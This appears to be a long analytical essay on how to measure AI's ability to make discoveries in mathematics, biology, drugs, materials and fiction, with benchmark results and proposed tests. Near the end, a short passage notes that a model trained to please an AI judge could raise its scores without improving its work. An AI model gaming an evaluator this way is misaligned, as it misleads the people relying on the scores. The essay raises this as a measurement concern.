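Until recently, researchers mostly tested AI's mathematics on problems with known answers. FrontierMath, one of the hardest sets, contains problems like those a doctoral student might spend several days solving. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. The best score was 19% in April 2025, and OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.2 that December. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on LEAP's 2025 panel expected a score of 75% by 2030, and that 23% of the experts expected at least 90%.

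A high score on FrontierMath can't show that AI makes discoveries, because every problem in it has an answer that somebody already knows. The benchmark also gives full marks for a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Open problems have no known answer to leak, and a proof checker can check the whole argument. But they range from problems that generations of mathematicians have failed to solve to ones that have received very little attention, so a count of solved problems means little without the number of attempts and some idea of who chose the problems and how.

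An early experiment reported how many problems the AI attempted. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months, so the impressive part was how many areas one system covered.

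OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt for each. The figures below come from Xena, from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) and from Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

| OpenAI's October release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
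| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Manuscripts with Lean code | About 45% |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 |
| Of these, theorems whose code leaves out the paper's main result | About 38 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |

OpenAI's model fully solved or made partial progress on about 9% of the problems. This figure isn't comparable to AlphaEvolve's 34%, because the two teams chose different problems and defined success differently. Still, hundreds of results from single prompts are better evidence of what AI can do without an expert's guidance than one famous proof is.

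OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code, and neither did roughly 400 others, so more may contain mistakes. Even when a paper has Lean code, a computer may not have checked its main claim. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but counting every theorem with code as a checked main result would overstate the total by about 15%.

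A better test would fix the list of problems in advance. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, could supply them. Mathematicians would rate the importance of each problem before any AI attempted it, and a proof checker would verify the solutions. The test would become less useful over time because later systems could learn from published solutions. Nobody would know the highest possible score, because some statements may be impossible to prove or disprove.

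### Riemann, Yang–Mills and 9/4

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extended to every complex number *s* except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½. A proof would guarantee that a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

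The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof Alpöge announced. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis exactly, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that Breitner's checker took just over three minutes on a large machine and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge also announced a proof of the "generalized" hypothesis, but Sutherland points out that it covers only one family of related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions.

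Alpöge describes himself as playing an important part at the start and Claude as doing most of the work near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, with dozens of steps that left him in awe. His timeline runs from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Anthropic could measure how much his guidance mattered by giving the same model the same literature without his hints. If the model found the proof again, the checker would confirm it.

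OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory needed more human judgement to check, because a proof checker can't test whether a formal statement captures what physicists mean by the theory. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of this in October. The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and that half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

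The most striking result in theoretical computer science concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to fall to 2. OpenAI claims that an AI-generated proof shows the best possible exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. The proof came in two parts (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. In November it added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

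Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof confirmed what they expected. The exponent of 9/4 contradicts a common expectation, so checking it matters much more. The exponent's practical value is uncertain. Other things being equal, reducing it from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations about fivefold for matrices with a million rows, but the exponent ignores constant factors, which can make a method useless at any size a real computer can handle.

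### Why forecasters were surprised

In 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems. The median answer was 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. AI met the condition in September 2026 with Navier–Stokes, and again in November with Riemann. A 60% chance over fifteen years is a constant annual chance of about 6%, so the median expert probably thought a solution this soon was very unlikely.

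Many others shared the experts' view. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. As late as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected it in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it around 2035.

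In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came three months later, but at the time nobody had a scale that showed how far away it was. Anthropic announced that the failed attempt had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That judgement was reasonable, because a method that covers two-thirds of the zeros may never cover the rest.

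Forecasters then became much more confident that another Millennium problem, P versus NP, would be solved soon. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Forecasters can use a proof checker to confirm that AI has solved a problem, but it gives them almost no warning beforehand.

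### Is solving a problem the same as understanding it?

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies' pursuit of solutions harms mathematics. Tao had explained how solutions relate to understanding in a March interview, which Williams quotes. Mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between existing areas.

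The Riemann proof is a good test of their argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may well contain the new ideas Tao hoped for, but mathematicians still have to extract them.

The best reply to the medallists is that understanding can come after the proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how Peter Scholze, himself a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a difficult proof of his. He had "small lingering doubts" about it and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), says the team confirmed and simplified the proof without fully understanding all of it. Alpöge likewise expects others to simplify his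 proof enormously. The new proof of the faster matrix method also suggests that people can work with what AI produces, though the outside researchers may have used AI too.

This reply shows that an unreadable proof can be valuable, but Scholze could explain the ideas behind his own argument, and nobody can yet do that for the whole Riemann proof. The reply also doesn't address the medallists' complaint that the first team to prove a theorem gets the headlines, even if another team spends years making sense of it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but have a similar worry about formalisation. They think a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage, whereas a coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery.

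Testers could measure whether an AI's explanation of a new proof improves mathematicians' understanding. They could randomly assign mathematicians to study either the explanation or the best earlier literature, then ask both groups to solve related problems without AI. If those who read the explanation solved more, they would have learned something they could use beyond that proof. The result would depend on which problems the testers chose, and a clear explanation of a minor theorem might score higher than a difficult explanation of a major one.

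Proof length would be easier to measure. If an AI cut a proof from 17 million lines to 100,000 and the checker still accepted it, the AI would have found structure that the first version obscured. But short proofs can be cryptic, and an AI rewarded for brevity might make them more so. A more useful measure of a new theory would be how many existing proofs become shorter when mathematicians adopt its definitions. Good theories often shorten proofs by turning separate tricks into cases of one idea.

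Researchers could test whether AI can invent a theory by training a model only on work that predates a known theory and seeing whether it produces something similar. For an old theory, there may be too little earlier text to train a strong model, and for a recent one, it is hard to remove every later hint from the training data. The AI might also invent a different theory that is just as good, which the testers would need a way to recognise. A panel would have to make the same judgement to decide whether a discovery was "Nobel-caliber".

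Whether AI can prove a given open theorem is *directly measurable* if experts can vet the formal statement. How well AI helps people understand mathematics is *measurable by proxy*, through what they can do after reading its explanations. The importance of a new theory is *observable only after the fact*, because it depends on what other mathematicians later do with it.

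## Can AI find a cure or a new material, and how soon would we know?

A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but only an experiment can show whether a molecule shrinks tumours or a battery lasts ten years. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers design tailor-made cancer cures and new materials for storing energy. AI already matches specialists at some of the laboratory and computer work behind such discoveries. In drug development, though, most of the delay comes after that work.

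### Which steps of a discovery have a test?

An empirical discovery takes roughly seven steps, and the benchmarks cover the middle ones best.

| Step | Example: a new cancer drug | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Which tumours to work on | None in wide use |
| Form a hypothesis | Blocking a certain protein will stop them growing | Forecasting the results of studies |
| Design a test | Choose the cells, doses and controls | Questions about troubleshooting experiments |
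| Run it | Grow the cells and treat them | Mostly demonstrations in automated laboratories |
| Interpret it | Decide whether the drug caused the effect | Data-analysis problems |
| Have others repeat it | Another laboratory gets the same result | None in wide use |
| Show that the result is useful | Patients live longer | None; this takes clinical trials |

AI does well at interpreting data. On CompBioBench, a set of computational biology problems from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions, according to *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark, Claude matched PhD-level experts on 76 problems and did better than panels of scientists on 23 harder ones. AI can be less reliable at collecting data. When Laura Luebbert and her team had several AI agents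 fetch virus sequences from a public database, even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a dependable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the agents could use a conventional program that retrieves the data the same way every time.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tests how well models can help design experiments with the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. An unreleased model recently scored higher on it than any other model the group had tested. Safety training complicates such comparisons, because a model that has the knowledge can still score low by refusing to answer. On SecureBio's tests of pathology and molecular biology, two older models refused 35–90% of the questions but did better than the new model on those they answered.

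Forecasting results is harder, at least in medicine. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that six models averaged 62 on energy storage and 38 on cancer therapy. The highest scores were 96 and 58. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 25 questions on energy storage and 14 on cancer therapy, but the gap is a reason not to assume that AI will be equally good at both of the scenario's examples.

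There is no good benchmark for choosing research questions because a question's value may not become clear for years. Testers could compare an AI's choices with a funding committee's, but then the AI would lose marks for choosing a promising question that the committee had missed.

### Proteins that bind in the laboratory

AI companies' best laboratory evidence so far comes from protein design. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a common exercise is to design a small new protein, or binder, that sticks to a chosen target. Laboratories can make a batch of designs and measure within weeks which ones bind.

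In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported binders for all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 designed the binders' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures on its own* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%.

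More than half the successes came from one target, the immune protein IL-17A. Oaoage's *OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6* (2026) lists 18 binders for it and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the other four targets. If OpenAI divided the designs equally, the success rate ranged from 28% on the easiest target to under 2% on the hardest, and replacing one target with another could have halved or doubled the overall rate. OpenAI also had GPT-6 models redesign the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. That task is easier because each design started from a protein that already worked.

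*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger trial run by Anthropic. Two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, compared with a usual success rate that Anthropic puts at 10–15%. For one target, RBX1, 40% of the designs from Claude Mythos Preview bound, compared with 3.7% of those that people had entered in an earlier competition. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. The exception was a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, for which none of 90 designs bound.

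OpenAI and Anthropic tested different abilities, so their results don't show that Claude is two and a half times as good as GPT-6.2 at this. Four of OpenAI's five targets were also on Anthropic's list, but OpenAI tested whether a general model could do the geometry itself, while Claude ran existing design programs, with up to 12,500 hours of processor time and a long set of instructions that Anthropic's staff had written. A fair comparison would give both models and a team of human specialists the same targets, programs and computing budget, and send all the designs to one laboratory without saying who made them.

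Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's binders, considers Claude at least expert-level at running protein-design tools, but says AI can't yet "solve all diseases". A binder still has to avoid binding to other proteins, survive in the body, have the intended effect and do no harm. Anthropic also says that binders this small aren't a standard type of drug. The results are good evidence that AI can do weeks of a specialist's work in a day or two, but they have little bearing on whether any of these proteins will help a patient.

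### An enzyme system with no known function

Binder design starts with a chosen target. In September 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a more open-ended task. About 950 of them spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One of the systems sits beside a series of DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

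In early October, nobody knew what the CRISPR-like system does, and there was already a dispute over who had found it first. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

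If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same pattern independently, which makes the pattern more likely to be real and shows that AI can find something specialists consider worth pursuing. Mestre's doubt about human guidance would remain, because a scientist who suggests which family of enzymes to search has already made one of the most valuable choices. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing every instruction its staff gave and every document the agents read, so that other scientists could repeat the search without the hints.

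The history of CRISPR shows how hard it can be to judge a new pattern's importance early on. Japanese researchers described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and experiments showed in 2007 that they belong to a bacterial immune system. In 2012 researchers turned that system into a tool for cutting DNA, and in 2023 regulators approved the first medicine based on it. A judge in 1988 would have had no good reason to call the repeats a major discovery. Most odd patterns in DNA never lead to a medicine, so a judge today can't assume that Claude's will.

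### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories let AI carry out experiments as well as propose them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. GPT-5 wrote each experiment as a digital file, a program checked that the equipment could carry it out, and robots ran it and sent back the results. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. The Decoder reports that the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre and that the cost of chemicals per gram fell from $60 to $26.

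Here AI could repeat the steps from hypothesis to interpretation with little waiting because people had already chosen the goal, each experiment was quick, and every recipe could be clearly scored by its cost per gram. Many industrial problems have those features, but a search for the cause of a disease has none of them.

An automated laboratory can wrongly report success when its own software checks the results. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in California had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the laboratory's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds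 whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. AI has improved since then, but an automated laboratory still needs outsiders to check what it has made.

In January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that they had used AI to look for a battery electrolyte, an example closer to the scenario's energy-storage materials. The software cut about 32 million candidates to 18 in roughly 80 hours. Making one of them and building it into a working battery took months, and a working battery is still far from a product.

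### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

Drugs take the longest to go from a promising design to evidence of whether they work. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the furthest along of the drugs whose makers credit them to generative AI. It is a pill meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used its software to identify the protein TNIK as a target, then to help design a molecule to block it.

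| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| About 2019 | Software picks the target |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses a molecule to develop |
| November 2021 | First volunteer receives the drug |
| 2023 | Phase IIa trial begins in patients |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the phase IIa results |
| July 2026 | Insilico starts the phase III trial |
| September 2026 | First phase III patient receives the drug |

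The last two dates come from the company's announcements, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) and a September release from Insilico Medicine (2026). The phase IIa trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety.

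The main phase III trial of nerandomilast, a recent drug for the same disease, began in autumn 2022, followed 1,177 patients for a year, and led to US approval in October 2025. On the same schedule, rentosertib could be approved around late 2029, ten years after Insilico found the target. Choosing the target and designing the molecule took less than two of those years. If AI had done both instantly, the whole project would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

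AI could save more time by choosing drugs that don't fail. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the few AI drugs to reach clinical trials have tended to do better than others in phase I, though the advantage may not last. Phase I mostly tests safety, and many drugs fail later because they don't work. A drug that Verge Genomics developed with AI for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. In a mid-stage trial, a drug from Recursion, another AI-focused company, proved safe but showed little evidence of working (Fortune, 2025). As of July 2026, no AI-discovered drug had won US approval, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

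It may take a long time to learn whether AI drugs are better than ordinary ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50% of ordinary drugs pass phase I, 30% of those pass phase II, 60% of those pass phase III, and regulators approve 90% of the drugs that pass all three. About 8% of drugs that enter trials would then reach patients. If AI raised the phase I rate to 85% and changed nothing else, the total would be about 14%. That would be a large gain for the industry, but around 200 AI drugs would have to finish their trials to give an 80% chance of detecting it statistically.

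### Why a benchmark can't confirm a cure

The rapid scenario ignores regulatory delays, so an unapproved cure could count, but researchers would still have to follow patients to see whether it worked. Doctors can't call a cancer treatment a cure until patients have gone long enough without a relapse, which takes years for many cancers. If an AI designed a real cure in November 2030, the panel voting a month later couldn't yet know that it was a cure.

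Tailor-made treatments can arrive much faster than ordinary drugs. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that they and their colleagues had designed in about six months for his mutation. His disease had a known genetic cause, and blood tests could show an improvement quickly. But tumours contain many mutations and evolve to resist treatment, so early shrinkage doesn't guarantee survival.

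If every patient gets a different drug, researchers can test the method of designing drugs instead of any single drug. They could randomly assign patients to an AI-designed treatment or the best existing one. If the AI-designed treatments cut the share of patients who relapse within two years from 50% to 25%, a trial with about 60 patients in each group would probably detect the difference. The trial would still take two years after the last patient joined, plus the time to make more than 60 different drugs to a medical standard.

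Batteries are quicker to test. A battery fully charged once a day for ten years goes through 3,650 cycles, which would take a laboratory ten months at two hours a cycle. Machine learning can shorten this. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues predicted the lifetimes of one type of lithium battery from its first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. But they had trained their model on similar batteries that had already worn out, and no such batteries exist yet for a new material. Batteries also age while idle, which fast cycling can miss. And a material that works in a coin-sized cell may be too expensive or too impure when a factory makes it by the tonne.

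### Drug sales as an outcome measure

LEAP has tried to avoid judging individual discoveries. In one question, it asks what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. A drug counts only if it has passed its trials and sold, so companies can't raise the figure with impressive demonstrations. Counting only recent approvals also keeps sales of decades of older drugs from obscuring sales of the new ones.

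Bilodeau puts the time to develop a drug at up to 15 years, so the figure for 2030 will still mostly reflect AI from around 2015 to 2022. If AI became ten times better at designing drugs in 2027, the improvement might have little effect on sales until the late 2030s. Sales also depend on price and on how common a disease is, so one popular weight-loss drug could outsell a dozen cures for rare cancers combined.

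Deciding which drugs count as AI-discovered will get harder. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in phase III trials in 2025, came from a search that combined physics simulations with machine learning, and people disagree about whether it qualifies. Once every company uses AI at some stage, the share of new drugs counted as AI-discovered could approach 100% even if AI had hardly improved them. Trial success rates and the years from target to approval would be better measures of AI's contribution, but they would be available just as late.

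### Tests with a past knowledge cutoff

Testers can avoid the wait by giving a model only what scientists knew at some past date and asking it for a discovery that people have since confirmed. If a model with no knowledge after 2010 proposed using CRISPR to edit genes, testers would know at once that the idea was good.

As with mathematical theories, it is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the test. A scan of an old paper may come with a modern summary, and a database may label a gene with a function that biologists discovered years later. Search tools make such leaks more likely. Anthropic included two targets from Adaptyv Bio's latest competitions in its protein trial so that Claude couldn't rely on designs it had already seen. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised answers may have affected some of its protein benchmarks.

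A test question can also give away the answer. "How could these bacterial repeats help to edit genes?" contains most of the discovery, and even a vaguer question about the repeats points the model to the one oddity, among thousands, that is worth studying. To test whether AI can choose a research question, testers would have to give it everything known in 2010, ask what to work on, and find a way to grade good ideas that nobody has tried. Forecasting questions have a milder form of this problem. If 70% of the studies in a test found that a treatment worked, a model that always predicts success would score 70%.

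If an AI forecasts the results of unfinished experiments, it can't have seen the answers already. Hundreds of clinical trials report results every year, and most of them register their plans in advance. Testers could ask an AI, specialists and investors to estimate the chance of success for every phase III trial due to finish in the next 12 months, then compare their forecasts with the results. An AI that clearly beat the specialists could help companies drop bad drugs years earlier. However, the test would measure how well the AI judges drugs that other people developed, which is a *proxy* for its ability to find a better one.

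Whether a designed protein binds or a new recipe cuts costs is *directly measurable*, usually within weeks. A tailor-made cancer cure or a better energy-storage material is *observable only after the fact*. If a cancer cure were designed at the end of 2030, we would probably not know reliably whether it worked until the mid-2030s at the earliest.

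## Can AI write a prize-worthy novel, and who could tell?

In the rapid scenario, AI writes a novel of Pulitzer or Booker calibre, a step above the publishable 100,000-word novel of the moderate scenario. A keen reader can finish a novel in a weekend, so judging one doesn't take years, as it does with a cancer drug. But readers disagree about novels, and no objective test can settle which of them is right. AI has already beaten trained writers in blind comparisons of short excerpts. The evidence about whole books is much weaker, partly because a fair test would take over a thousand hours of reading.

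### What goes into a prize-worthy novel

The phrase "prize-worthy novel" combines length, consistency of plot and character, style, originality and literary worth. Length is trivial to measure, since a program can count the words. The other four are progressively harder to measure, in the order listed.

To check consistency, a language model can list every stated fact about each character's age, injuries, whereabouts and knowledge, and look for conflicts. Testers can measure how well this works by planting 50 contradictions in published novels and counting how many the model finds. It will raise false alarms over deliberate contradictions, such as when a narrator lies or a character is mistaken. A good score is also little evidence that the model can judge a novel's quality, since a perfectly consistent novel can still be dull. Great novels can contain mistakes too. Arthur Conan Doyle put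 Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the second, and few readers have minded.

Programs can also compare the style of AI fiction with that of admired books. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) sets up such a comparison with 258 novels that won or were shortlisted for major literary prizes. Comparisons like this can show that AI uses a narrower vocabulary than good novelists do, but they measure originality poorly, because a novel that blended the features of past winners would match them closely without doing anything new.

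Originality is also hard to judge from one book. An AI novel may seem fresh until you read 20 more from the same model and find the same twist in half of them. Testers could give a model the same brief 50 times, give that brief to 50 novelists, and measure how much the plots in each set overlap. If the AI's plots overlapped much more, the model would be less inventive than its best single book suggests. But this test wouldn't detect a model that borrowed 50 very different plots from older books.

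### Blind tests on 450 words

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the main blind experiment on literary style. In it, 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models got the same instructions. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

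The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements. Chakrabarty and his co-authors also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works.

| Share of comparisons that AI won | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | About 27% | About 57% |
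| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | About 29% | About 51% |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are converted from published odds ratios, which can make results look more dramatic than they are. Among MFA-trained readers, fine-tuned AI had an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality, which means it won about 58% of comparisons. Those are odds of about 1.4 to 1, not 1.87 to 1, because the odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Each is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and 1.4 squared is about 1.9. The 95% confidence interval converts to between 52% and 63%, so fine-tuned AI had a real but modest lead among expert readers.

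The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the trained readers scored 0.67 and the general readers 0.12. General readers as a group preferred AI, but they hardly agreed about which AI excerpts were better than the excerpts they were compared with. Their votes are good evidence of popularity. The trained readers seem to share a standard, though some of it may be a taste they picked up in similar writing programmes.

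Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing habits that trained readers dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt that Pangram rated as probably AI. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for only about a sixth of that effect.

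*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, but after the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its excerpt in 62%. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred AI. This experiment also used 28 MFA writers and 50 authors, so the data probably overlap and the result shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In interviews, some of the experts were shaken to learn what they had preferred and began to question what good writing is.

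Both experiments tested imitation. The human competitors were trained writers copying Han Kang on commission, so an AI could beat them without matching Han Kang. Fine-tuning also trained the model on everything the author had published, and few people could prepare that thoroughly for a 450-word exercise. The task gives no credit for originality, because an excerpt that developed the author's style in a new direction would score lower on fidelity. However, the three models in the 2025 experiment (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were all from 2024, and newer models may do much better from a prompt alone.

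### Why excerpts say so little about whole books

A 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that an excerpt this long isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. That is fair for style, but many faults in a novel involve two passages that may be hundreds of pages apart. A novel of that length contains about 222 such excerpts, or about 24,500 pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction. A single excerpt also can't show repetition across the novel. A reader may admire a comparison between grief and weather on page 3 but be annoyed if it is still recurring on page 200.

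Chakrabarty and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that models couldn't yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words, though they expected this to change. They also put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text at $81 per author, about 0.3% of what their MFA writers would charge for a novel. That figure excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. An editor who spends six months cutting, reordering and rewriting the text may deserve much of the credit for the result.

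*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels. In close reading, readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%. When they read for immersion, as people normally read novels, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which could easily be chance. They praised the human translations more for naturalness and for drawing them in. Human authors created the plots and characters, so the experiment can't show whether AI can invent a story, but it suggests that readers can notice weaknesses in AI prose over 25 to 30 pages even when each paragraph is acceptable.

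The same experiment gives reason for caution about using AI models as judges, even though they can read a novel in minutes for a few dollars. Every automatic measure the researchers tried, including the AI judges, favoured the machine translations that readers liked less. An earlier paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that AI judges could favour the first or the longer answer, and found some signs that they favour their own answers. Testers can cancel the order bias by running each comparison in both orders. A preference for AI prose is much harder to correct, and it would directly bias a contest between AI and human novelists. A company that trained a model to score well with an AI judge might therefore raise its scores without improving its novels.

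### The cost of a proper test

A better test would have people read whole novels without knowing who wrote them. Suppose each reader gets one AI novel and one human novel and picks the better. To estimate AI's share of wins to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

comparisons. At 250 words a minute, two 100,000-word novels take about 13 hours, so 96 comparisons take some 1,280 hours. At $25 an hour, the reading would cost $32,000. At the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid their experts, it would cost $128,000. An AI company could easily afford either.

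A margin of error of 10 points is small enough to detect a large lead but too large to detect one as small as the 58% in the excerpt experiment. Testers would need about 300 comparisons and 4,000 hours of reading to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that small.

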